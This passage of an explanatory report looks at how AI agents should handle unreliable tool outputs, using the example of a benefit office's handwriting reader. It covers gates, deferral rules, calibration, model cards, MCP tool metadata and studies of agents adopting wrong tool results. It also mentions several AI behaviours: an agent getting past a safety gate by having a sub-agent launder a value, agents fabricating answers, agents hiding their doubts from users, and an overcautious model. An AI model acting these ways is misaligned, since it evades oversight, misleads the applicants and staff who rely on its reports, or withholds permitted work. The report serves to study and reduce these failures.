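A gate also has to cover every route to the action. If it checks only values that come directly from the document reader, an agent could bypass it by having a sub-agent copy the rent into a typed summary. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A more dependable safeguard is to store each value's origin with it, so that the gate can still identify the rent as handwritten.

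### Learning when to hand a case to a person

A fixed threshold considers only how often the tool is wrong. Learning to defer also considers how often a person would be wrong on the same input. Developers collect past cases with the tool's answer, a person's answer and the correct one. They then train a separate component to choose, for each new case, whichever of the two has the lower expected cost. If *h* is the person's chance of error and *c* the price of their time, the component should hand over when

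pL > c + hL

The results can be surprising. Suppose an error costs £100, and the reader misreads 4% of neat handwriting and 20% of messy handwriting. The clerk misreads 1% of the neat fields and 19% of the messy ones. The expected costs are:

| Handwriting | Accept the reader's value | Ask the clerk | Telephone the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat | £4 | £3 | £10 |
| Messy | £20 | £21 | £10 |

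A confidence threshold would send the messy fields to the clerk, who is hardly better at them than the reader. A learned rule would send the clerk the neat fields instead and, if phone calls were an option, use them for the messy fields.

To learn this, the component needs records of how accurately the clerks read different kinds of handwriting, and those records go out of date when the staff change. The component is also a trained model, so it may make worse decisions for kinds of input that are rare in its training data. It is also harder to audit than a fixed threshold, because an auditor has to test a learned rule to find out what it does.

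### Choosing a tool that is easier to inspect

The office can also change the costs by buying a different reader. Suppose one product misreads 14% of handwritten fields instead of 12%, but shows the clerk an enlarged image of the field and marks the character with the lowest confidence score. If this cuts the price of a check from £2 to 50p, the clerk still catches 90% of errors, and each missed error does £50 of harm, the expected cost of a handwritten field is £1.20, compared with £2.60 for the more accurate reader.

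The marking could backfire if the clerk looked only at the marked character and missed errors elsewhere. The less accurate reader would still be cheaper as long as the clerk caught more than 70% of its errors. An office choosing between products should therefore time its clerks and count the errors they miss, as well as compare the products' error rates.

### Correcting confidence for each group

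Thresholds work only if *p* is right. The reader that gives every field 96.8% confidence would lead both an agent and a gate to treat handwritten fields like typed ones. The reader's developer, or anyone else who knows the true values of enough fields, can correct the scores before they reach the agent.

Multicalibration requires scores to be accurate within each of many groups, which may overlap. Let *f(x)* be the reader's stated confidence on field *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. For every group *g* and every confidence level *v*, the average gap must be small:

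| E[ y − f(x) given f(x) = v and x in g ] | ≤ α

Here *α* is the largest gap that the developer will tolerate. A simple procedure searches for a group and confidence level where the gap is larger than *α*, shifts those scores by the gap, and searches again. In the form example, it would lower the score for handwritten fields from 96.8% to 88% and raise the score for typed fields to 99%. If the tool's readings of photographed forms then turned out to be less accurate than their scores implied, the procedure would lower those scores too, which might make the scores for handwriting inaccurate again and require another round.

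The procedure always finishes. If a correction covers a share *s* of the fields and moves their scores by *Δ*, the average squared error of the scores falls by *sΔ²*. That error can't go below zero, so only a limited number of corrections larger than *α* are possible, as long as the procedure ignores groups too small to measure. Correcting the scores doesn't make the reader more accurate, so the 24 wrong handwritten values are still wrong, but the agent now has the right *p* for deciding what to do with them.

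Group-wise conformal prediction replaces the single reading with a set of possible readings. The developer promises that the set will contain the true value at least, say, 95% of the time for each group. To keep the promise for handwriting, the developer

1. collects handwritten fields with known values, for instance 199 of them
2. gives each field a score of 1 minus the probability that the reader assigned to the true value
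3. sorts the scores and takes the 190th smallest as the cutoff, because 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190
4. includes, for each new handwritten field, every reading whose score is no higher than the cutoff

If the cutoff is 0.92, the set contains every reading with a probability of at least 8%. If the reader assigns a rent an 88% probability of being £710 and a 9% probability of being £110, the set contains both figures. The agent can use the set like the list of alternatives described earlier. Typed fields have their own cutoff, and their sets would usually contain a single reading.

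Without separate cutoffs, the sets could meet a 95% guarantee over all fields while containing the true value for 99% of typed fields and only 79% of handwritten ones, since 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%. Separate cutoffs prevent this, but the guarantee for handwriting is an average over all handwriting, so the sets could still fail more often for the messiest writing. The guarantee also holds only while new forms resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs.

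Both methods require someone to identify the right groups and collect enough examples of each, and conformal prediction also requires a reader that outputs its probabilities. Neither method determines who should make the final choice, because an agent can use a corrected score as easily as a gate can.

### Predictability against fit to the case

People who favour gates want to know in advance how the system will treat a form. With a gate, two applicants with the same kind of form get the same treatment, and an auditor can rerun the decision. An agent may weigh the costs differently from one form to the next, and its written explanation may not give the real reason for its choice.

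People who favour judgment point to forms that the rule's writer didn't foresee. A handwritten rent figure might normally affect only a statistical return, so the gate lets it through. But if the applicant's covering letter says that a court will use the same record next week, *L* is much higher. An agent that reads the letter can take this into account, while a gate that checks only the field type would still let the figure through.

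By Anthropic's own criteria, a gate suits some of this work. Askell and colleagues write that rules make most sense when errors have very serious consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A £1,000 benefit decision arguably meets the first condition. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that it also meets the second, because the agents they tested often failed to decline when they should have. The case for a fixed rule is weaker for a £50 error in a statistical return.

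Mistakes in setting *L* can be expensive under either arrangement. If the office assumes £50 of harm when the true figure is £1,000, it acts on typed fields and checks handwritten ones, at a total cost of £10,800 per thousand fields instead of £4,400. If it assumes £1,000 when the true figure is £50, the total is £3,640 instead of £920. Underestimating the harm is the more expensive mistake in this example, and the applicants bear most of the cost.

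With a gate, the £50 is written down and somebody has approved it, so an applicant or a regulator can challenge it. But if the figure is wrong, the gate repeats the mistake on every form until someone challenges it. If the agent estimates the harm itself, its mistakes may vary more from form to form, but there may be no recorded figure to challenge. The office could blame the developer for the agent's poor judgment, and the developer could reply that the office never said what a wrong rent would cost. Requiring the agent to record its values of *p* and *L* for each decision would help, though the office would still have to answer for letting the agent choose them.

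The office could also combine the two approaches by using a gate to set the minimum level of caution and letting the agent add a check or a phone call, but never remove one. Askell and colleagues propose a similar asymmetry for instructions of doubtful origin, where Claude can be less wary of a request to be more cautious than of a request to be less cautious. The agent that read the covering letter could then send the rent to a clerk, and an agent that was wrongly confident in a handwritten figure could not skip the check. The office would need to count these additions, because each costs £2 or £10 and an agent told to be careful can be too careful, as Claude Opus 4.7 was in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

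## Whether the weakness is documented where an agent can read it

The thresholds for acting, checking and declining are useful only if someone has measured the reader's error rate on handwriting. Often nobody has, and even when someone has, the figure may be in a document that never reaches the agent or the gate.

### What a model card should contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every trained model come with a model card of one or two pages. The card describes the model, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and its results. The *factors* section lists what might change the model's accuracy, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or microphone, or the lighting. The *quantitative analyses* section gives separate results for each factor, with confidence intervals where possible.

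The card should also give results for combinations of factors, because results for single factors can hide a problem. In the police face recognition test, for example, the overall false match rate for Black subjects hid a large difference between men and women. If developers think a factor matters but haven't tested it, they should name it and explain why not.

One of the paper's two example cards documents a model that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on pictures of celebrities, grouped by gender and age. The model had a much higher *false discovery rate* for older men than for other groups, so a larger share of its "smiling" results for them were wrong. It also had a higher *false negative rate* for men overall, so it missed a larger share of smiling men than of smiling women. The card lists skin type, camera and lighting as factors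 that could matter, but gives no results for them because no public dataset of smiles had those labels.

The false discovery rate is more useful to an agent, because the agent knows the model's result but not whether the person was smiling. That rate depends on how common smiles are. Suppose a detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 5% of unsmiling photographs. About 5% of its "smiling" results are wrong if half the people are smiling, but about 33% are wrong if only a tenth are. A published false discovery rate therefore applies to the agent's work only if its mix of inputs is similar to the one used to measure the rate.

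### What developers publish

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, calls every model's description page a "model card", even if the page lacks the contents a model card is meant to have. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards, using data from October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. Cards that reported results tended to give one figure for a whole test set.

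One of the researchers wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. Testing a model separately on each kind of input takes much longer, which may be why so few developers do it.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 model documents for 22 items of information and found that 18 of the items were each missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents described situations in which people should not use the model. In 45 of them, the developers linked to an academic paper without summarising the key information, so an agent given only the document would have to get that information from the paper.

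Those surveys are old, but reporting is still incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

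These findings cover how developers ran and described their tests, not how often they report results by kind of input. They still suggest caution about any figure an office finds. If a supplier reports that its reader gets 12% of handwritten fields wrong, the office often can't tell which settings the supplier used, and probably nobody else has repeated the test.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some disclosure for high-risk systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for the specific people or groups the provider intends it to be used on. Annex IV requires the technical documentation,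 which regulators can inspect, to include accuracy for those groups as well as overall.

These duties were due to apply to benefit decisions from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act may not get the handwriting figure to an agent. Handwriting should count as a circumstance that affects accuracy, but it is not a group of people. The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, and the Act doesn't require them to be machine-readable. A general-purpose document reader is also unlikely to be high-risk by itself. If someone builds it into a high-risk system, its supplier would have to agree in writing to give them the necessary information, but the Act exempts most free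 and open-source tools from that duty.

### How the choice of groups changes the gap

A developer who reports results by group has to choose the groups. Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice and others like it can change an evaluation's conclusions. The table illustrates this for the form reader, using the error rates from the earlier examples, in which older applicants were more likely than others to fill in the form by hand.

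| Groups compared | Lower error rate | Higher error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and handwritten fields | 1% | 12% | 11 points | 12 |
| Typed fields and messy handwriting | 1% | 20% | 19 points | 20 |
| Other applicants and older applicants | 2.1% | 6.5% | 4.4 points | 3.1 |

The form reader makes the same mistakes in every row. A regulator would want the comparison by age, because it shows whom the errors affect. But an agent that relied on that comparison would needlessly doubt older applicants' typed forms and trust younger applicants' handwriting too much.

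People can also mistake the cause of a gap in accuracy. Barocas and colleagues describe a NIST test in which face recognition software missed more matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted in its report that the cause might be the time between the two photographs. Test conditions can also hide a gap. In poor light, face detection works less well for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so a test in good light would not reveal the difference.

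Small samples make any gap uncertain. Suppose a test finds that 12% of handwritten fields are wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 24% if the test used 50 fields, 8% to 17% if it used 200, and 10% to 14% if it used 1,000. When an error costs £50, any of these samples is large enough, because checking is the cheapest response across all three ranges. When an error costs £1,000, the agent should check if the error rate is below 8% and decline if it is above, so 50 fields are too few and 200 are barely enough. If the 200 fields came from only 20 applicants, the uncertainty would be greater, because one person's fields tend to be right or wrong together.

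Combining factors makes the samples even smaller. Barocas and colleagues report that women with darker skin appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one face dataset and 4.4% in another. In the form example, perhaps only 20 of the 200 handwritten fields come from photographed forms. Five errors among those 20 would give an error rate of 25%, with an interval from 11% to 47%. That interval is very wide, but all of it is above the 8% threshold, so the agent should decline these fields when an error costs £1,000. Developers should therefore publish results for small groups, with the counts, instead of omitting them as unreliable.

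### What a tool's description contains

An agent normally sees a tool's description, not its model card. The description often comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. In the version of 28 July 2026, a tool definition can include a name, a title, a text description, icons, the expected input, the structure of the output and some annotations (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The annotations in MCP's schema are another title and four hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. There is no field for accuracy, either on average or by kind of input.

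The format for results has the same gap. It includes an error flag, but a misread rent would arrive with the flag set to false. Each piece of content can also have a priority from 0 to 1, which measures how important the content is, not how confident the tool is in it. A developer can add a confidence field to the tool's output, but the standard doesn't require one.

In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed questions for judging new annotations. One is what a client (the software that connects the agent to the tool) would do differently because of the annotation. Given a warning about handwriting, the client could send handwritten values to a clerk. Another question is whether an annotation is useful only if the client trusts the supplier, since a supplier can lie. Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate their tools' accuracy but little reason to invent weaknesses, so an agent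 can act on an admitted weakness more safely than on a claimed strength.

Five proposals for new annotations were open at the time, and none of their titles mentioned accuracy. The group behind this work also planned to consider annotations on tool results, not only on tool definitions. Result annotations would better suit tools whose accuracy varies by input, because a tool that reads documents could mark each value it returns as typed or handwritten. The next version of the Model Context Protocol standard is planned for release on 30 March 2027.

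When the tool is another agent, the calling agent may instead read an Agent Card, the format for describing agents in Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025. In version 0.3, from July 2025, the card lists the agent's provider, version, address, login methods and skills. Each skill has a description, tags, example requests and the formats it accepts and returns. The card has no accuracy field either, though a developer can put accuracy information in a skill's description or define an extension for it.

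Agents cope fairly well when other parts of a description are missing. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 212 tasks with full or incomplete tool documentation. Removing the descriptions of the tools and their parameters lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 64.9% to 62.4%, and that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 62.0% to 56.9%. The researchers suggest that the stronger models worked out what the tools did from clues such as their names. Newer models may be better at this, but a name such as "read_form" doesn't indicate that the tool misreads handwriting.

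### A reliability entry for the form reader

The office can add the missing information itself. MCP lets developers attach custom data to a tool under a key called `_meta`, and the March post recommends this for information that matters mainly when one organisation runs both the tool's server and the client. The form reader's definition might look like this, with the input format left out:

```json
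{
  "name": "read_form",
  "description": "Reads the fields of a scanned form. Misreads about 12% of handwritten fields and 1% of typed fields. Confirm handwritten values that affect a decision.",
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/reliability": {
      "toolVersion": "4.2",
      "testedOn": "2026-10-15",
      "testedBy": "benefit office",
      "errorMeans": "value differs from what the applicant wrote",
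      "results": [
        { "fieldType": "typed", "fields": 800, "errors": 8 },
        { "fieldType": "handwritten", "fields": 200, "errors": 24 }
      ],
      "untested": ["photographed forms", "non-Latin scripts"],
      "ifUnsure": "handwritten"
    }
  }
}
```

The error rates appear twice, once for a gate and once for the agent. A gate can use the counts under `_meta` to calculate the error rate and its confidence interval. But ordinary client software ignores custom keys it doesn't recognise, so the agent may see only the description. Reading the description may or may not make the agent rely less on handwritten values.

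The last line makes the gate treat a field as handwritten if it can't identify the type. MCP's existing hints have similarly cautious defaults. For example, clients should assume that a tool with no annotations may destroy data.

Testing 1,000 fields costs £2,000 if a clerk finds the correct value for each one at £2 per check. If each error costs £50, knowing the separate error rates saves £680 per thousand fields compared with using the average, so the test recovers its cost after about 3,000 fields.

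### Matching an input to a group

To use the entry, the agent or the gate has to identify whether a field is handwritten or typed. This is usually easy if the software has access to the page and not just the extracted text. The labels don't have to be perfect. If a classifier labels 95% of each kind of field correctly, the fields it labels handwritten have an error rate of 10.1% instead of 12%, and those it labels typed have 1.1% instead of 1%.

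It is much harder when the groups are made up of people. To apply the police test's error rates, an agent would have to judge from a photograph whether someone is a Black woman. Barocas and colleagues warn that such guesses can be inaccurate and that imposing labels on people is ethically questionable. Inaccurate guesses are also not very useful. Suppose a quarter of applicants are older and the agent guesses each applicant's age group correctly 70% of the time. Error rates for the people it labels older and for the rest would differ by 1.4 percentage points, while the true gap between the age groups is 4.4.

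Where possible, developers should describe the inputs a tool handles less accurately by features that software can measure. Bhat and colleagues cite Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces, as a good example. According to the card, the model may perform worse when the target is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when more than 20% of it is hidden, or when the light is poor. A speech recogniser's card could list similar conditions for background noise and recording quality.

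These measurements don't capture every weakness, since a clear recording can still contain an accent the recogniser handles badly. One solution is to apply the cautious rule to everyone, as with the higher threshold in the police test, so that nobody has to guess a person's ethnicity. Another is to use the tool's record with that person. If a caller has had to correct two of the first five answers, the agent has good reason to confirm the rest, whatever the caller's accent.

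Some inputs fit more than one group or none. A handwritten field on a photographed form belongs to two groups, and the office may have no error rate for the combination. The agent could use the higher of the two groups' error rates as a minimum, because a bad photograph is unlikely to make handwriting easier to read. For a type of input that nobody has tested, such as a form in a non-Latin script, even the error rate for handwriting may be too low, so the agent should confirm the value or decline to use it.

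### When the documentation is out of date

Upgrading a tool can make a correct entry in its documentation wrong. The second example card by Mitchell and colleagues covers two versions of a model that detects toxic comments. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later version treated such terms more evenly. An agent relying on a card written only for the first version would distrust results that had since improved. An outdated card could also lead an agent to trust results that have become worse, which is more dangerous. One of the speech recognisers in the study by Metzger and colleagues became much worse for one accent after an upgrade.

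Clients can't reliably detect such a change through MCP. A server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a supplier can replace the model behind a tool without changing the list. Servers should also report their software version with each result, but nobody verifies it, and under the schema clients are not supposed to change their behaviour because of it. The office therefore needs its supplier to announce upgrades, preferably under a contract that requires it.

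The office can also keep its 1,000 test fields and run them through the reader regularly. This would reveal an upgrade the supplier didn't mention, and each run costs little because the office has already paid for the correct answers. It would need new test fields when the forms change, for instance if more applicants start sending photographs.

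## Whether agents notice wrong results that carry no error message

An agent with no documentation for its form reader could still avoid using a wrong rent if it noticed that the figure looked wrong. If agents reliably notice such errors, it is safer to let them choose whether to act, check or decline. Noticing matters most when the result arrives, because the fabricated answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* began with agents accepting faulty data when they first received it.

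To notice a wrong result, an agent needs something to compare it with. The agent may already know the answer, be able to work it out, or find something elsewhere in the task that contradicts the result. When a tool reads a handwritten rent as £710, the agent has little to compare that figure with. Several experiments have used easier cases, in which the agent could often have found the right answer without the tool.

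### A broken calculator

In an early test for *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong calculator result. Each result had one wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best performance without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

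A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 already scored 86% and 93%, and gained only two or three points.

The models were better at spotting a wrong result than at replacing it. When asked only to accept or reject the calculator's output, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time without any warning. The smaller models, once warned, also rejected many correct outputs. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error, so agents may miss a rent of £710 misread as £110, which is a £600 error but changes only one character.

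Sun and colleagues also tested a tool that makes natural mistakes, an object detector for a household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 saw the picture and the detector's labels, and had to reject labels that would spoil the task. Their best F1 scores were 69 and 67 out of 100, and the models did slightly worse when they were also given the detector's confidence scores.

### Fourteen models and three tools

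These models are old, and they judged single outputs they were given. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own tool calls. The researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemini, Gemma 4, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families, and altered only the part of each tool result that mattered to the answer.

- *Web search:* Agents answered 418 factual questions from search results that GPT-5.6-Luna had rewritten to support a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the wrong answer could be plausible (a former chancellor), unrelated ("11") or invented (a made-up name).
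- *Sub-agent:* Agents summarised papers and novels from another AI model's five-sentence reports. In the plausible condition, a false claim replaced a main point of the report. In another condition, the report kept all its true claims and gained a false one.
- *Code:* Agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided the output by a factor of between 1.01 and 2 for a plausible error, and between about 2 and 101 for a large one. They also reversed the sign in half the problems.

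The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the wrong content. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
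| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

The override rate is stronger evidence of a problem, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept what a search returns. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results. The override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%), even though trusting a search over memory makes more sense when facts change quickly.

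When the tool was code, agents adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. The higher figure is the closer comparison for a misread rent, which keeps its sign. Rates also varied widely by model. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of plausible errors from code, while Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of those from code and 67.7% of those from search.

The instructions told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, which may have contributed to the results for code. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead, average adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. For search results, changing the source made little difference (75.4% against 77.4%).

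Yang and colleagues also tried plausible search errors on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The margins of error are at least ten points, which is too large to rank the models. The results suggest that stronger models also abandon correct answers, though less often than the average of the 14.

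Errors reduced accuracy more in tasks that combined tools. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, average accuracy fell from 98.4% with correct results to 19.8% with plausible errors from both search and code. In another test, agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents, and adopted its false claim 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but some answers the models "knew" were probably lucky guesses among four options. An agent with a form reader is in a similar position, because it usually has no other source for the rent.

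### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents sometimes doubt a result and use it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in runs where the final answer contained a plausible error. In the code tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these runs and the correct value in 64.2%, but warned the user in 6.9%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and the correct value in 73.0%, but never warned the user.

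GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict much less often, in 14.6% of such runs with search and 4.1% with code. But OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a doubt. The count also includes remarks about formatting and rounding, so some of the conflicts were unrelated to the altered value.

Across all 14 models and every kind of alteration, 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error from search or code included a warning to the user. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which gave them in 53.3% of its search cases. Without Muse, the figure was 1.5%.

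Repeated tool calls may explain why some agents kept a value they doubted. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when the tool's results were wrong. But the tool altered every result for a given problem by the same factor, so repeating a calculation returned the same wrong number, which an agent could mistake for confirmation.

The models' internal activity also differed between wrong and right results. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity for each of three models, using only runs in which the model had accepted the result, and the AUROC was at least 0.993. Some of the wrong results had the wrong sign or were many times too large, so a single wrong digit might be harder to detect.

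An office that can read its agent's full reasoning could send a field to a clerk whenever the agent expresses doubt. It would first need to measure how often agents express doubt about correct results, because the figures on reasoning cover only runs in which the agent adopted an error.

### How often agents report a problem

Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* examines what agents wrote after a bad result. The agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. In most trials, Kraishan made one call time out, report a missing tool, reject a renamed parameter or return a plausible wrong value. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the planned fault never occurred.

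Another model read each tool result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. As noted earlier, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of explicit failures and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call succeeded, so silent errors raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Some silent errors were fairly easy to spot, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold.

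If agents had the same rates on handwritten fields, 12% of which are wrong, they would miss 41% of the errors, and only 23% of the fields they reported would be wrong. A clerk who checked only the reported fields would find about twice as many errors per field checked as one who checked every field, but would never see the errors the agent missed.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a stricter definition of noticing, which required an agent to identify something wrong and act on it. They started ten models partway through recorded e-commerce workflows, after a result that was correct, plausible but wrong, or visibly broken.

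| Model | Noticed silent errors | Noticed explicit failures | Success after correct result | Success after silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6% | 57.9% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 59.4% | 71.6% | 36.3% |

These two models were the best at noticing silent errors. Their scores can't be compared with Kraishan's 58.8% because the definitions differ too much, but in both studies explicit failures were easier to notice than silent errors. Across the ten models, agents noticed 34.2% of numbers moved into a neighbouring range but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow.

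Noticing an error did not guarantee success. The experimenters designed the workflows so that agents could recover the correct value by calling the original tool again. Among runs in which the agent noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded when it called the tool again and 38.7% when it didn't. Calling again would not recover the correct value from a form reader that repeats its mistakes.

### Does extended reasoning help?

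The two main studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3 adopted plausible errors less often with reasoning, whichever of the three tools it used. For the 235-billion-parameter version, adoption fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with code. But Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points on average and by 16.6 points for Qwen3.

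The difference in measures could explain much of this. Yang and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Kraishan counted written reactions, so Kraishan's count treated an agent that noticed an error and said nothing as having missed it. A reasoning model may work out and use the right answer without mentioning that the tool was wrong, and so do well on Yang's measure but badly on Kraishan's.

The faults also differed. Kraishan's comparison of reasoning models combines silent errors with three kinds of explicit failure, so it doesn't test silent errors alone. The arithmetic problems suited reasoning because a model could recalculate the answer, whereas Kraishan's agents often had to remember an earlier state of the task.

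Reasoning models in Kraishan's study changed their next action after a fault 10.4 points more often, but they were no more likely to recover. To recover, an agent had to leave the files, bookings or other records in the same state as a fault-free run. An agent that told the user a wrong figure but changed no records could still count as having recovered. Yang and colleagues would have counted this as an adopted error.

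The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Yang and colleagues reported warnings only for answers that adopted an error, so their figures don't show how often models mentioned errors they avoided. An office that turns on extended reasoning may get fewer wrong answers where the model can work out the right one, but it has no reason to expect more warnings.

### Telling agents to compare, verify or disclose

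Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. In *Compare*, the agent was instructed to compare the result with what it already knew and with the task's requirements. In *Verify*, it was instructed to run a different check, not just repeat the call, if a result conflicted with its knowledge. In *Disclose*, it was instructed to describe any conflict to the user and explain which value it had used. The table shows the percentage accuracy when the tool was right and how often, in per cent, agents adopted plausible errors when it was wrong.

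| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

*Compare* reduced adoption most for search and sub-agents but made agents doubt some correct results. With search, almost all the lost accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. *Verify* barely reduced accuracy, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Its effect also depended on the model. In the code tests, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not change Gemma 4 31B's.

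*Disclose* had the smallest effect on adoption. The instruction was mainly meant to make agents more open about conflicts, which the table doesn't measure because it doesn't count warnings.

Kraishan's prompt, which asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected, had no measurable effect. Reports of silent errors went from 60.6% to 59.6% across tests with and without reasoning. Here too the two studies' measures differ, because an agent can stop using a wrong value without writing about it. The *verify* instruction also told agents what to do about a conflict, while Kraishan's only told them to look for one. Kraishan tested a single model family, and some of the models in the other study didn't respond to instructions either.

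Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a prompt that makes agents notice more errors may not improve their answers much. They told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and to consider whether it needed checking before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents recovered the right value and then lost it, for instance by merging two options when the task was to choose one.

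The warning in *Tools Fail* had a much larger effect, perhaps because the models only had to examine one sum, while an agent filling in a form also has to attend to the rest of the task.

### Further training

Training did less than the best prompts. Yang and colleagues applied four methods to Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B, and tested the results on search:

- *Imitation* trained the models on successful runs with correct search results. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with correct results fell by 11 points and adoption of errors rose by 12.
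- *Imitation with recoveries* added runs in which an agent had resisted a wrong result. Adoption fell for Qwen3-30B but rose for the other two.
- *Preference training* showed the models pairs of responses to the same wrong result and favoured the one that resisted it. Adoption fell for all three, but the largest drop was from 83.1% to 78.4%, for Qwen3-30B.
- *Reinforcement learning* rewarded correct answers. It preserved accuracy, but adoption fell slightly for Qwen3-30B and rose slightly for the others.

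A fifth method trained Gemma 4 12B to imitate a teacher model's probabilities. Gemma's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

These small experiments are weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by training against tool errors on a large scale. The preference training used 327 pairs of responses, and the imitation examples all came from Qwen, which may have made them less suitable for the other models.

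The researchers also tried shifting a model's internal activity towards the pattern that followed wrong results. On 100 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-30B adopted 45% of plausible errors after a small shift, down from 58%, and remained as accurate as before when the tool's result was correct. A large shift lowered that accuracy from 100% to 10%.

### When a misleading tool is worse than no tool

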